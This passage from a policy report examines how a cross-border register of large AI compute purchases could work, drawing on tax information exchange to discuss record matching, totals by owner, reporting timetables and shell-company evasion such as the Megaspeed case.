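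| Design | Who learns the Singapore company's total | Main danger to secrecy | What a competitor's government could learn | Who has most reason to join |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Records go to the country of residence | Singapore | The buyer's government may be the hidden customer | Little, unless it is the buyer's own government | Countries where large buyers are based |
| Every participant gets a copy | All participants | A leak anywhere exposes the whole register | Every reported contract | Countries without a developer to protect |
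| Central index with alerts | The countries that host the sellers, and usually Singapore | The index is an attractive target for spies | Totals above the threshold, if it is on the alert list | Countries with sellers, buyers or both |

The choice affects how willing a country like Malaysia would be to join, because it hosts many data centres but few large AI developers. If records went to the customer's country of residence, Malaysian sellers would report a lot and the Malaysian government would get almost nothing in return. With an index, the government would learn which customers on its territory were also building up capacity elsewhere.

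The index is the best of the three designs, mainly because it gives the total to governments that can act on it and keeps most commercial details in their home country. Its greatest difficulty is political, because neither the United States nor China would readily trust an operator that the other could influence. Each could also make the totals incomplete by withholding its own entries. A smaller group of countries that make chips or host large data centres could start without waiting for both, although it would probably include the United States and exclude China.

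### Why CRS records cannot serve a second purpose

The millions of records that governments already exchange about companies would reveal little about compute, so a second system would not simply duplicate them. The existing records show an account's year-end balance and the income it earned, but not what the holder bought. If a company paid a cloud provider USD 5 million in March, the only trace in the CRS would be a smaller balance in December.

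Article 22 of the convention is also a legal obstacle. It requires the receiving country to keep the information secret. Only people and bodies concerned with tax, including the courts, may see it, and they may use it only for tax purposes. A country can use a record for something else only if the law of the country that supplied it allows that use and that country's competent authority agrees. If an AI safety agency in Singapore wanted to search the records that Singapore's tax authority had received from 80 partners, it would need permission from all 80, and some could not give it without changing their laws. A country that leaves the convention must still keep the data secret for as long as it holds them.

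Sending new compute records through the convention would not solve the problem. The convention covers information that is foreseeably relevant to taxes. A large cloud contract might qualify, because many countries charge value-added tax on cloud services, but the limits on use would still apply. Records of imported chips would be even harder to include, because the convention excludes customs duties.

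Article 21 creates another difficulty because it lets a country withhold information that would disclose a trade, business or industrial secret. This seldom matters for a savings account, but the size and starting date of a large compute contract could easily be a business secret, and a cloud company would have a strong incentive to claim that they are. A compute agreement would need a clause that stops governments from refusing on this ground alone. The convention already sets a useful precedent by barring a country from refusing to supply information solely because a bank holds it.

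A compute register would therefore need its own treaty or agreement. The drafters could copy much of the convention, including its strict limits on use, which might persuade cautious governments to join. They would have to decide whether a government could use the records to enforce export controls, collect tax or investigate its own companies' competitors. A narrow purpose, such as identifying large purchasers and checking their safety obligations, would attract more members. Outsiders can review whether governments respect such a limit. The OECD's *Country-by‑Country Reporting* (2026) covers 142 jurisdictions that exchange, or have committed to exchange, tax reports on multinational groups, and its review includes "appropriate use" of the reports.

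### How long a new kind of record takes

Governments have extended tax exchange several times since 2014, and even modest changes took years. The OECD and the G20 finished the latest amendments to the CRS in 2023. Countries then had to change their laws by the end of 2025 so that banks could collect the new information in 2026 and authorities could exchange it in 2027. They also had to sign an addendum to the multilateral agreement and rewrite their software. Of 124 jurisdictions, 84 planned to be ready in 2027, and the other 40 wanted up to three more years. Adding a field to an existing record, such as the role of a controlling person, therefore takes at least four years and in some countries up to seven.

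Crypto-assets needed a separate system because many people hold them through exchanges that are not banks. In 2022, the OECD published the Crypto-Asset Reporting Framework (CARF), which requires crypto exchanges and similar firms to report their customers much as banks do. By January 2026, 76 countries had committed to it, according to Parrinello. Each country is due to start exchanging this information in 2027 or 2028.

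Switzerland was technically well equipped to exchange crypto data. In 2026 its tax authority exchanged information on about four million financial accounts with 113 states (TicinoNews, *La Svizzera ha scambiato dati finanziari con 113 Stati*, 2026). In June 2025 the country's government, the Swiss Federal Council (2025), proposed exchanging crypto data with 74 partners, excluding the United States and Saudi Arabia, starting in 2027. That November, a parliamentary committee suspended its discussion of the partners. The Swiss Federal Council (2025) then announced that the crypto rules would become law in January 2026 as planned but would not apply that year.

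*Swiss Federal Council Names 57 Partner Jurisdictions For Crypto Tax Reporting* (Faridi, 2026) reports that a year later the government approved a shorter list of 57 partners and postponed the first exchange to 2028. The rules and the format already existed, so the delay came from deciding who should receive the data. That decision would be much harder for compute records. In *Switzerland has done little more than bare minimum to improve transparency*, Knobel and Michel (2026) argue that Switzerland tends to accept such reforms only after sustained pressure from abroad. They write as critics, but the history of the CRS partly supports their claim.

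Online platforms are a more encouraging case. In 2020 the OECD published model rules under which firms such as Airbnb and Uber report what people earn through them. The European Union adopted similar rules in a directive in March 2021. Platforms began collecting the data in January 2023 and filed their first reports a year later, less than four years after the OECD published its rules. The EU could move faster because it could amend an existing directive on tax cooperation and because its law binds all member states.

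The EU's platform rules also depart from the residence rule in a way that would suit compute. When someone rents out a holiday home, the record goes both to the country where the owner lives and to the country where the home is. A cloud company might sell access to chips in Malaysia through its Irish subsidiary. If the report went only to the seller's country, Malaysia would not receive it. A compute record should name the country where the chips are and also go to that country's government.

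Fewer countries have agreed to exchange information on real estate. By January 2026, 26 had committed to share what is "readily available" in their own files, with no standard form for a third party to fill in. A compute register that relied on whatever governments happened to know would be equally patchy.

Governments could shorten the wait for a compute register by requiring sellers to report domestically before any international agreement exists. They would then have records to exchange on the day an agreement took effect, and would already know which definitions caused problems.

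### The countries inside and outside the exchange

Most of the places that matter to compute oversight already take part in the CRS. The table shows how many partners each one sent records to, according to the OECD's 2025 review, and its rating for performance in practice.

| Jurisdiction | Partners in 2018 | Partners in 2025 | Rating in practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | 52 | 81 | On Track |
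| Hong Kong | 40 | 84 | On Track |
| Singapore | 50 | 86 | On Track |
| Malaysia | 42 | 87 | On Track |
| Japan | 55 | 87 | On Track |
| United Arab Emirates | 43 | 81 | On Track |
| British Virgin Islands | 50 | 76 | Partially Compliant |
| Russia | 50 | No data | No data |
| United States | Outside the CRS | Outside the CRS | None |

China's participation in the CRS shows that it will send sensitive financial records to foreign governments under common rules. It benefits directly, because it receives information on its own residents' money abroad. A compute register would offer China less, especially if the United States used the records to enforce chip controls. If governments simply adopted the OECD's list of CRS participants, the register would also lack the United States, which designs most advanced AI chips, and Taiwan, where TSMC makes most of them.

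The United States receives data through 113 agreements under FATCA. In the most common type, foreign banks report their American customers to the local tax authority, which forwards the records to the IRS. In the other type, the banks report to the IRS directly. Some of the agreements also oblige the United States to send information back, but it sends much less than it receives. It does not report account balances or the people who control a foreign company with an American account. In those agreements, the US government acknowledges that the exchange should become equal and commits to supporting the necessary legislation, but Congress has not passed it after more than a decade.

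This gap gives people who want to avoid the CRS a reason to move their money to the United States. Casi and colleagues compared the CRS laws of 41 countries in 2019 and called for international pressure on the United States to join. They argued that the exchange could help substantially only if it left no attractive place to hide money. *Cross-border tax evasion after the common reporting standard* (Casi, Spengel and Stage, 2020) used data on the bank deposits that residents of one country hold in another, and found that deposits in offshore centres fell after countries adopted the CRS. It also found signs that some money had moved to the United States, which it described as a potentially attractive location for tax evasion.

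That evidence is suggestive but not conclusive. The figures are totals for pairs of countries, so they can't show whether any one person moved money from Jersey to Miami. American interest rates also rose in those years, which gave honest savers a reason to move deposits to the United States. The data cover bank deposits but not shares or bonds, and they list a shell company's deposit under the company's country instead of its owner's. The shift could therefore be larger or smaller than it appears.

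A similar gap would affect compute differently because data centres can't move, but customers can switch to any other data centre with free capacity. If the United States stayed out, a buyer who wanted privacy could rent chips in Texas, where several of the largest cloud companies have room for customers of this size. The effect would probably be worse than for tax, because American companies own most of the world's AI compute but manage only part of the world's offshore wealth.

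The crypto framework, CARF, suggests how the United States might come to join a compute register. The country has said it intends to adopt CARF by 2029, and the Treasury sent draft rules to the White House for review in 2025, according to Forbes' *OFFSHORE CRYPTO* (2025). Bloomberg Law's *Business Input on US Treasury Crypto Rules to Inform OECD Tweaks* (2026) reported that the OECD was still waiting for the rules in April 2026. PYMNTS, a payments news site, quotes a presidential working group's concern that American crypto exchanges were at a "structural disadvantage" because their foreign competitors did not have to report. A compute register could appeal to American cloud companies for a similar reason. They already have to investigate some foreign customers, and they would lose less business if their competitors had to ask the same questions.

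### A withholding tax and an export licence

Under FATCA's 30% withholding tax, a bank that received USD 100 million a year in American interest and dividends could lose USD 30 million of it, which was probably far more than it earned from its American customers. Few international banks could do without American investments, so nearly all of them complied.

The United States could apply similar pressure through chip export licences. It could refuse advanced chips to any data centre that did not report its large customers, or to any country that did not join the register. The November 2026 rule already makes some exports depend on who a data centre's customers are. A data centre with 10,000 H100s earns about USD 175 million a year if it rents them all out at the earlier price of USD 2 per chip-hour, while each of the Singapore company's contracts is worth about USD 5.5 million. An operator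 that expected to need new chips would be foolish to risk losing access to them by hiding one such customer.

A licence requirement has two weaknesses that the withholding tax did not. First, the tax would have reduced a bank's income every year, whereas refusing a licence affects only future shipments and leaves installed chips working. The pressure would still be considerable as long as operators replaced their chips every few years. Second, banks had no substitute for the American financial market, but chip buyers can turn to Chinese companies, whose products will become more attractive if American chips come with conditions. The threat of refusing a licence weakens as those products become more successful.

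Refusing a licence is also a cruder penalty than a tax. It could close down a whole project over one missing report, and officials might hesitate to do that to a company in an allied country. A smaller penalty, such as a limit on the number of chips or a shorter licence, would be a more credible threat.

FATCA's critics objected that one country was making foreign banks pay to enforce its taxes. The cost was substantial, and Casi and colleagues say it was partly responsible for the worldwide interest in a common standard. Privacy and secrecy laws in many countries also forbade banks to send a foreign government the customer reports FATCA required. Agreements between governments resolved this conflict by letting banks report to their own governments instead. A data centre in Germany would have the same problem if a US licence required it to send personal details of a customer's owners to Washington.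 A licence condition could therefore start the reporting in some countries, but others would need an agreement between governments and a national law.

The objections to using export licences are stronger in one respect, because there is no agreement about who may buy computing power, whereas everyone accepted that the United States could tax its own residents, even if they disliked its methods. A government that saw the register as a tool of American trade policy might discourage its companies from cooperating. US officials could also trade away the condition in negotiations with China, as they have already done with the Affiliates Rule.

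The pressure would be easier to defend if the United States accepted the same duties as everyone else. Export licences cannot impose those duties on an American cloud company that installs chips at home, because it does not need a licence. Congress would have to require American sellers to report their large customers, both foreign and domestic, and allow the government to share those records. After their experience with FATCA, other governments would be wise to insist on that law before sending any records.

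## Matching records and adding up purchases

Before anyone can add up the contracts from Malaysia, Japan and Germany, software or an official has to identify all three as belonging to the same Singapore company. Tax authorities have done similar matching with foreign bank records since 2017, but they only have to match each record to one of their own taxpayers. A compute register would also require matching the records to each other.

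### From the tax number to the clerk

Suppose the Spanish tax authority receives the British bank's record from the earlier example. A typical matching program first removes spaces, punctuation and accents, so that two ways of writing the same name or number look alike. It then searches the taxpayer files for the TIN. If it finds the number, it should also compare the name or birth date, because a valid number may belong to someone else.

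If the TIN is missing or unknown, the program tries to match the name, address and birth date. Spaniards normally have two surnames, so the British bank may have written "Maria Garcia" where the Spanish file has "María García López". The birth date is the most useful of these details, because only about 1,500 of Spain's nearly 50 million residents share any one date of birth. Within that group, the program can accept names that differ by a letter or two, such as Gonzalez and Gonzales. It can also swap the day and the month in case someone typed them in the wrong order.

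A clerk examines the remaining records, and might recognise an old address or conclude that the account holder has never paid tax in Spain. Some authorities are still developing these methods. According to the OECD's *Tax Transparency in Asia 2025* (2025), a group of Asian tax authorities completed a step-by-step guide to cleaning and matching CRS data only in 2024.

### Scoring a doubtful match

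Often some details agree and others do not. In *A Theory for Record Linkage* (1969), the Canadian statisticians Ivan Fellegi and Alan Sunter set out a way to score such cases, which statisticians now call probabilistic record linkage. It needs two probabilities for each detail. One is the chance that the detail agrees when both records belong to the same company, which is below 100% because people make typing errors and companies move. The other is the chance that it agrees when the records belong to different companies. The weights are:

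agreement weight = log₂ (chance of agreement if same company ÷ chance of agreement if different companies)

disagreement weight = log₂ (chance of disagreement if same company ÷ chance of disagreement if different companies)

The program adds up the weights, and each extra point doubles the odds that the two records belong together. The table uses invented probabilities for a record from Malaysia and a record from Japan, at least one of which lacks a valid company number.

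| Detail | Agrees if same company | Agrees if different companies | Weight if it agrees | Weight if it disagrees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company name | 90% | 0.1% | +9.8 | −3.3 |
| Address | 80% | 1% | +6.3 | −2.3 |
| Year of registration | 95% | 5% | +4.2 | −4.2 |
| Director who signed | 60% | 0.2% | +8.2 | −1.3 |

Suppose each country's list has 1,000 records and 100 companies appear once on both lists. Only 100 of the million possible pairs are correct, so the odds against a random pair are about 10,000 to one. A pair needs about 13.3 points to have an even chance of being correct. If all four details agree, the score is 28.5 and a match is almost certain. If everything except the name agrees, the score is 15.4 and a match is about 80% likely. If only the address and the year agree, the score is 5.9 and the chance of a match is below 1%.

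Fellegi and Sunter's method accepts pairs of records that score above an upper cut-off, rejects pairs that score below a lower one, and leaves the rest to clerks. Raising the upper cut-off reduces false matches and lowering the lower one reduces missed matches, but either change gives the clerks more pairs to review.

The simple version of the score assumes that the details agree or disagree independently, which is a poor assumption for shell entities. A law firm may form fifty companies in one year and give them all its own address and the same director. Two of these companies with different owners would score 15.4, the same as two records of one company that had changed its name. The program should therefore give less weight to an address or director that appears in hundreds of company records.

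False matches and missed matches also have different consequences in the two systems. If a tax authority makes a false match, it may question an innocent person about a stranger's bank account. A false match in a compute register would make a total too high, and officials could usually correct it by phoning the sellers. A missed match could hide a buyer of frontier compute, so the register should send even fairly weak matches to a clerk.

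### How many records find their taxpayer

The Global Forum asks its members each year what share of the records they receive they can match to a taxpayer. The OECD's *15 Years* (2024) gives the averages:

| Year | Matched by software | Matched by software or clerks |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 63% | 68% |
| 2020 | 68% | 77% |
| 2021 | 70% | 81% |
| 2022 | 74% | 80% |
| 2023 | 75% | 80% |

The total match rate rose quickly until 2021 and then stopped rising. Software kept improving, but it seems mostly to have taken over matches that clerks would otherwise have made. In *Pioneering Global Progress in Tax Transparency* (2023), the OECD expected the rate to increase as the system matured, but a year later it was still about 80%. An unmatched record is not always a failure, since the account holder may have moved away or never had a tax file.

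Regional and national figures vary widely. Asian members matched an average of 67% of records automatically in 2024, up from 60% the year before, although only eight of them supplied a figure. Boas and colleagues collected these rates from European tax authorities:

| Country | Year | All accounts | Accounts of companies and other entities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Norway | 2022 | 96% | Not available |
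| Spain | 2022 | 96% | Not available |
| Belgium | 2018 | 95% | 72% |
| Germany | 2022 | 82% | 39% |

Other published figures differ slightly, partly because they count different things. Belgium's Court of Auditors found that about 4% of the information on people who held accounts directly was unusable for 2016 and 2017, even after clerks had tried to match it. CIJ Europe's *Common reporting standard helps curb tax evasion* (2025) gives a range of 86% to 92% for the study by Boas and colleagues, which the German economic institute DIW Berlin helped to produce. The study's own range is 82% to 96%. Parrinello describes that wider range as the rate for individuals, but the study gives it for all accounts. This distinction matters little because individuals hold nearly all the accounts.

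All these rates are percentages of accounts, not of money. In Germany, entities held 2% of the accounts but 50% of the wealth. Germany matched 82% of the accounts, but if large and small accounts are equally easy to match, it could connect only about 61% of the reported money to a taxpayer.

Boas and colleagues attribute the lower rates for companies partly to the lack of a globally valid company number. Foreign banks also often lack access to the number a company uses at home. When several people own a passive entity, the tax authority has to identify each of them separately. The earlier figure of about 60% for passive entities in Denmark and Great Britain is a different measure, the share of their accounts that came with information about the owner. A tax authority could therefore match a company correctly and still not know who owned it.

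### When all three matches have to succeed

Once a tax authority has matched a record, it can compare the account with the taxpayer's declarations. In Slovenia, taxpayers had already declared only 19.7% of the accounts that other countries reported for 2023, although they may not have had to declare all of them. If an authority matches only two of a taxpayer's three foreign accounts, it can still check the tax on those two.

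In the compute example, two out of three would not be enough. Each contract is for 5,000,000 TPP, so any two add up to 10,000,000, which is below the threshold of 12,000,000. The register would notice the Singapore company only if it connected all three. If each match succeeds independently with a probability of 0.8, the chance is:

0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.512, or about 51%

If each match has a probability of 0.9, the chance of matching all three contracts is 73%. At Germany's 39% rate for entities, it is only 6%. With a fourth contract of the same size, any three matches would be enough to exceed the threshold, and the chance would rise to 82% if each match had a probability of 0.8, or 95% at 0.9. Buyers far above the threshold are therefore easier to find than buyers just over it, even if some of their contracts go unmatched.

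However, the matches would rarely be independent. The company would probably give the same form to all three sellers, so a missing or incorrect number would affect all three records. If the three matches always succeeded or failed together, the register would find the total 80% of the time instead of 51%. But the other 20% of companies would stay hidden however many contracts they signed, and companies wanting to avoid attention would try to be among them.

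An average matching rate can hide this problem. Suppose a register covers 300 buyers, 15 of whom have something to hide. If officials can match 95% of the other 285 buyers but only 20% of those 15, the overall rate is 91%, which would be excellent by the standards of the tax exchange. But officials would have failed to match 12 of the 15 buyers they most needed to find. They should therefore test the register with invented buyers who try to hide, as well as measuring how many ordinary records they can match.

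A compute register could use even a false number if the company gives the same one to all three sellers. A tax authority that relies on the number cannot match any of the records to a taxpayer, but the register could still match them to each other and find that one unknown buyer controls 15,000,000 TPP. It should therefore add up contracts before it tries to identify the buyers, and include the records that no country recognises. The software would have to ignore obvious placeholders such as "000000000", or it would treat unrelated companies as one buyer.

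### Which contracts to add together

Adding up contracts by buyer is not enough if one owner uses several companies. Suppose the holding company in the British Virgin Islands also owns a company in Dubai, which rents 6,000,000 TPP from a seller in Brazil. Suppose too that a Chinese group owns the holding company and rents another 40,000,000 TPP in its own name. The register should calculate a total for every company in the chain:

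| Company | Its own contracts | Total with its subsidiaries |
|---|---|---|
| Singapore company | 15,000,000 TPP | 15,000,000 TPP |
| Dubai company | 6,000,000 TPP | 6,000,000 TPP |
| Holding company | None | 21,000,000 TPP |
| Chinese group | 40,000,000 TPP | 61,000,000 TPP |

Adding up purchases by ultimate parent would give officials a total of 61,000,000. Totals at lower levels of ownership would still be useful, because one of the sellers might have identified the holding company but not the group above it. The register should calculate the same totals for controlling persons, in case an individual owns several companies that have no common parent.

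Each contract needs its own reference number so that the software counts it only once in each total, even if the group owns the Singapore company through two holding companies. Under the CRS, when an account has several owners, the bank sends a record for each of them, so adding up the records counts the same money several times. When Danish officials corrected for this, their total for the wealth that individuals held in financial centres fell by 41%. A seller could also use the reference number to replace a record when it amended or cancelled a contract.

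The Danish correction assigns the money in a company's account to the people who control the company and drops the company's own record. Slovenia divides a joint account equally among its holders. Neither method would suit compute, because any one owner of a joint venture might use all its chips for a training run. If two groups each own half of a joint venture with 100,000,000 TPP, the register should count the full amount for both, although adding up the group totals would then overstate how much compute exists.

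The register would also need the dates of each contract. If the Singapore company rents 5,000,000 TPP in Malaysia from January to March, the same amount in Japan from April to June, and the same again in Germany from July to September, it never has more than 5,000,000 TPP at once. A register that added up the three contracts without their dates would show 15,000,000. With the dates, the register could calculate how much compute the company had on each day and flag the highest figure.

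But this daily figure alone would be easy to avoid. The company could save its partly trained model at the end of March and continue training it in Japan in April. At 40% of peak speed with 16-bit numbers, nine months on 5,000,000 TPP give about 3 × 10^24 FLOP, the same as three months on 15,000,000. The register should therefore also add up computing power over time, using the chip-hours that sellers report. It would have to treat this total as an upper limit, since the company might have used the chips for something else.

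### Repairing the records that fail

When a match fails, the receiving country can ask the sender for help. The tax authorities' standard error message could be used to notify Germany, for example, that a company number in an index does not exist. The German authority would then ask the seller to correct it. The message should identify only the faulty detail and not mention the buyer's contracts elsewhere, because the seller might pass that information on to the buyer or a competitor.

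Feedback of this kind has probably helped the tax exchange. Sarfo reports in Tax Notes, a tax news service, that the head of the Global Forum's secretariat credited much of the improvement in matching to comments from receiving countries. Some governments then gave their banks guidance, set up telephone hotlines and checked the records before sending them. Tax authorities also ask each other about individual records more often. The OECD counted 191 such requests in 2017 and 1,987 in 2023, still very few for the 134 million accounts exchanged that year.

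A compute register could follow up far more of its records because it would have so few buyers. The number of pairs to compare also falls faster than the number of records. With the probabilities in the earlier table, two different companies have a 0.05% chance of sharing both an address and a year of registration. About 60 of the roughly 125,000 pairs among 500 records would match on both by chance, compared with about 25,000 of the roughly 50 million pairs among 10,000 records.

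Clerks could examine 60 pairs in a few days, but not 25,000, so with a low reporting threshold they would have to choose which doubtful matches to check. The software could first connect contracts that share a company number, then calculate each buyer's total TPP as if the doubtful matches were correct. An official should look at a doubtful match the same day if it would take a group past 158,000,000 TPP. A doubtful match between two companies with 2,000,000 TPP each doesn't need checking, because together they would have only 4,000,000.

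### Comparing customer lists in secret

Governments might refuse to send even these short records to a central index. Malaysia and Japan could instead use a cryptographic technique called private set intersection to find the customers they have in common without revealing the rest of their lists.

In one version, each government encrypts the company numbers on its list with a secret key and sends the result to the other, which encrypts it again with its own key. Because the order of the keys makes no difference, a company on both lists has the same doubly encrypted value on each, while the values for all other companies remain unreadable. Related techniques can add up encrypted quantities, so governments learn only whether a buyer's total has passed the threshold.

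The secret keys are needed because a fixed public formula for turning company numbers into codes would not hide the customers' identities. There are only about 3 million LEIs, all of them public, so anyone who obtained the coded list could calculate the code for every LEI within seconds and look up the customers.

The financial intelligence units of EU countries, which receive banks' reports of suspicious transactions, have used a tool called Ma3tch to look for shared subjects by comparing coded lists. A compute register could use a similar approach, but it has serious limits:

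- In the basic version, a single wrong character produces a completely different encrypted value, so the two records no longer match. Some methods tolerate spelling differences, but they reveal more about the names.
- A government could add companies to its own list that are not really its sellers' customers, simply to find out whether they have contracts elsewhere. Requiring a seller's digital signature for each entry would make this harder.
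- Officials cannot examine near misses in another country's encrypted list, although these are often the records that most need a clerk.

Encrypted comparison would therefore work best for buyers with a valid LEI, who mostly have nothing to hide. Each country could first have clerks correct its own sellers' records, then compare the encrypted numbers with other countries' numbers. The technique might be most useful between governments that would not trust the same central operator, such as the United States and China.

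### The total arrives late

Tax authorities can tolerate slow records because they can usually still collect a tax debt years later, but delays make the records less useful. Norway reported making only limited use of CRS data before 2022, mainly because the records arrived too late, did not clearly identify the account's owner or the type of product, or gave uncertain amounts. In 2024, only 3% of the Global Forum members in the OECD's survey used the data to pre-fill parts of taxpayers' returns, partly because of mismatched reporting periods.

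The earlier example of a 90-day training run on 10,000 H100s showed how poorly the CRS timetable would suit compute. The table compares that timetable with faster ones for the same run starting on 1 January 2027:

| When sellers report | Latest arrival of the record | State of the training run |
|---|---|---|
| Once a year, with the CRS deadline for exchange | 30 September 2028 | Finished 18 months earlier |
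| Every quarter, within 30 days | 30 April 2027 | Finished a month earlier |
| Every month, within 10 days | 10 February 2027 | 49 days left |
| Within three days of giving access | 4 January 2027 | Just begun |

A late record would still show governments which company might have a powerful new model. But they could no longer ask about safety measures before training began or have a seller suspend the customer during it.

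Smaller clusters leave more time for reports to arrive. The invented Singapore company would need about ten months to reach 10^25 FLOP with 15,000,000 TPP, so a quarterly report at the end of April would arrive with six months left. But requiring fast reports only for large contracts would miss a buyer who assembled 160,000,000 TPP from 32 contracts of 5,000,000, and that buyer could reach 10^25 FLOP before the quarterly reports arrived.

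Monthly reports for every contract above the reporting threshold would be safer and should not be a great burden, because cloud providers generally bill customers every month. For the largest contracts, sellers could also report when the customer signs, which may be months before the chips are ready.

All participating countries would need to follow the same timetable, because the total is complete only when the last record arrives. If Malaysia and Japan reported every month but Germany kept to the CRS timetable, the register would show only 10,000,000 TPP for the Singapore company until as late as September of the following year.

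## Which shell arrangements would defeat the register

Better matching mainly corrects mistakes, and a buyer who wants to stay hidden makes few. It gives every seller a complete form with valid numbers and arranges its affairs so that the form is true, or at least hard to disprove. Tax evaders have used several such arrangements against FATCA and the CRS, and chip smugglers have used some of them against US export controls.

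Grunewald and Fist (2025), in *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority*, survey the smuggling reports for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. Smugglers typically set up a shell company in a third country, usually in East or South-east Asia, to buy the chips and ship them on to China. Setting up the company online costs a few thousand dollars and takes hours or days, while investigators may need years to expose it.

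Grunewald and Fist estimate that smugglers brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand chips into China in 2024. Their median of about 140,000 would fill fourteen of the 10,000-chip clusters in the earlier examples. They extrapolated from press reports with a probabilistic model rather than adding up confirmed cases. They also found 132 listings for controlled chips on Chinese online marketplaces, though some may be fake. This is good evidence that a large trade exists, but it only weakly supports any particular estimate of its size.

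### A company that buys for someone else

Under the CRS, if someone holds an account as an agent or nominee, the bank must treat the person they act for as the account holder. But the bank can only apply this rule if it learns of the arrangement. A trading company hides its owners even better, because the bank doesn't look for them. This is one reason so much company money went unreported at the Isle of Man bank.

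Grunewald and Fist cite a case from the news site The Information that shows the same method used for compute. A company in eastern China ordered about 2,400 H100s for USD 120 million through a broker in Malaysia. The broker helped it set up a Malaysian shell company with a website and an email address, and rented space in a Malaysian data centre to house the chips in case Nvidia sent inspectors. Some weeks later, the chips left for China. This account is a press report, not a court finding, and is based on procurement documents and interviews with smugglers, distributors and Nvidia employees. Nvidia has responded to such reports by saying it insists that customers and partners "strictly adhere to all export control restrictions".

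If a compute register had existed, the reseller would have reported a sale of about 38,000,000 TPP to a Malaysian company with a genuine company number and address. If an associate of the broker had owned the shares on paper, even a full search for owners would have led the reseller to name the wrong controlling person.

The payment is harder to disguise. A company that is a few weeks old cannot have earned USD 120 million, so someone else must have supplied the money. Compute sellers could ask large customers where their money comes from, as banks do, and record the answer. Many honest start-ups also rely on outside money, but they can name their investors.

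Sellers may not want to ask who ends up with their chips. Grunewald and Fist argue that US law encourages exporters to know as little as possible about this, because they face criminal penalties only for wilful violations. Some chip companies already verify addresses, ban resale in their contracts and audit their distributors. Grunewald and Fist think these steps help but won't reduce smuggling dramatically, since most of it probably happens after a distributor has sold the chips.

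They also propose rewards for whistleblowers, modelled on those of the US securities regulator. Rewards would be particularly useful against this arrangement because, when the documents are all consistent, it is mostly the broker, the nominee and a few employees who know the truth.

A blacklist is less useful, because the buyer can replace a front company as soon as it is listed. The think tank CSIS notes in *Entity List Additions Cool to Their Slowest Pace Since 2008* (2026) that procurement networks continually shift to new intermediaries, so a list that stops growing covers fewer of the relevant companies.

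### What is known about Megaspeed

Megaspeed, the Singapore cloud company that Nvidia stopped supplying in June 2025, is the best-documented case of a large buyer whose controller is unclear. AsiaOne's *What we know about Megaspeed, Singapore-based customer of Nvidia* (2026) cites business filings showing that its assets grew from USD 33 million in 2023 to USD 3 billion in 2024. Swiftdata, a Singapore company formed in October 2023, owns all of Megaspeed, and the same two Singapore citizens are the only listed officers of both companies.

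Liang (2026) visited Swiftdata's registered address and found an interior design firm there (*Swiftdata, owner of Nvidia-linked Megaspeed, lists address occupied by interior design firm*). According to AsiaOne's *Megaspeed's links to rural Australian store raise fresh questions in Nvidia scandal* (2026), Megaspeed registered affiliates in several countries with a 29-year-old who gave the address of a newsagent outside Melbourne. Neither address proves wrongdoing, since many honest companies use an agent's address.

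The filings would also have been a poor guide to who ran the company. Alice Huang, a Chinese businesswoman, reportedly stepped down as its managing director in late 2023. But US agents interviewed her as its chief executive in June 2025, according to a joint statement by the Department of Commerce and Department of Justice (2026). A seller who relied on the filings would have named two other people as running the company, though the filings were not necessarily false, because a chief executive need not be a listed officer.

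Singapore's government has since described Huang as one of the company's key controllers. The Straits Times' *US releases details of Megaspeed probe, says investigation began in 2024* (2026) reports that police warned her for knowingly giving inaccurate information that played down her role. They found insufficient evidence that she had committed offences over suspected false declarations about server purchases. Koh's *Alice Huang barred from re-entering Singapore after providing inaccurate information to police* (2026) reports that Singapore asked for information about the American server maker Supermicro in 2025 and received little help. Police are still investigating Megaspeed and six other people.

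The US Justice Department is leading a criminal investigation, but the joint statement announced no charges against Megaspeed. The Commerce Department put the company and six others on the Entity List on 23 November 2026 (Stanciuc, *US blacklists Megaspeed*, 2026). The other six include Swiftdata and Apex Enterprise Solutions, a Singapore company that belongs to the Chinese technology group Alibaba. In the rule, the department cited a "significant risk" that the seven companies are or will become involved in diverting chips, but did not say that any diversion had occurred (Bot Mutiny, *Megaspeed Added to U.S. Entity List by Commerce*, 2026).

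The largest figures come from internal documents that Reuters reviewed. AsiaOne's *Megaspeed records reveal $16.7b in Nvidia deals with Alibaba unit, Inspur-linked supplier* (2026) reports that they record contracts worth USD 13.3 billion for Nvidia hardware subject to US export controls, some of them with Apex. The Straits Times' *Megaspeed's US$13b in AI computing deals* (2026) describes a mixture of contracts, deposits, loans and linked transactions from 2024 and 2025, including agreements to supply Apex with computing capacity through 2028, so the total is not a count of chips delivered. Stanciuc (2026), in *Megaspeed records hit $13.3bn as Nvidia says its 'policy is to comply'*, mentions USD 3.6 billion in deposits from Apex and a USD 804 million order for Nvidia's GB300 systems from a supplier linked to Inspur, a Chinese server maker.

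The records do not show that the hardware reached China, according to Kagi News' *Megaspeed records show $13.3 billion in Nvidia chip contracts amid export probe* (2026). Megaspeed denies wrongdoing and describes its business as "legitimate and lawful". Nvidia received a subpoena but is not the focus of the investigation. The US attorney general said prosecutors had found no evidence that Nvidia or its chief executive had committed a crime.

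A register would have shown some of this much earlier, depending on its rules. Under the CRS rules for companies, Megaspeed's foreign suppliers would have reported it as an active trading company but not named its owners. Megaspeed would not have reported Apex, because Apex is an affiliate of a publicly traded group. If the rules had required full look-through to owners, the register would have listed Swiftdata as Megaspeed's parent and Alibaba as Apex's.

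The sums were large enough to notice. At an assumed USD 4 million for a rack of 72 chips, the GB300 order alone would buy about 14,500 chips. Even if each chip were only as fast as the older B200, together they would provide around 520 million TPP, more than three times the 158 million TPP required for a 90-day frontier training run.

If the chips stayed in South-east Asian data centres and Apex used them remotely, US rules probably did not forbid this before November 2026. A register would have revealed the rental, and governments could then have decided whether they objected. If someone instead sent the chips to China without a licence, that was illegal, and the rental contracts would have helped to hide it. The register entry would look the same in both cases, so officials would have to visit the data centres and count the chips.

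### Several buyers with different owners on paper

A buyer can escape the register's totals for companies, parents and controlling persons by using companies that have nothing in common on paper.

Suppose three Singapore companies sign the three contracts in Malaysia, Japan and Germany, and a lawyer, a cousin and a retired driver each own one of the companies. Each company gives a valid number and names its legal owner. The register then lists three customers with 5,000,000 TPP each. Ownership look-through does not help, because each chain ends with a real person who holds the shares.

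Tax authorities face the same problem when a family spreads its money among relatives, but they can at least tax the accounts they find.

*A Changing Export Control Landscape* (Tang and Tran, 2026), a think-tank paper for the Institute for Security and Technology, describes the weakness for cloud computing in general. Some members of the expert working group it draws on noted that if a buyer could split a sensitive training run across about ten clusters, governments might have to set the threshold at a tenth of the size of the run they want to detect.

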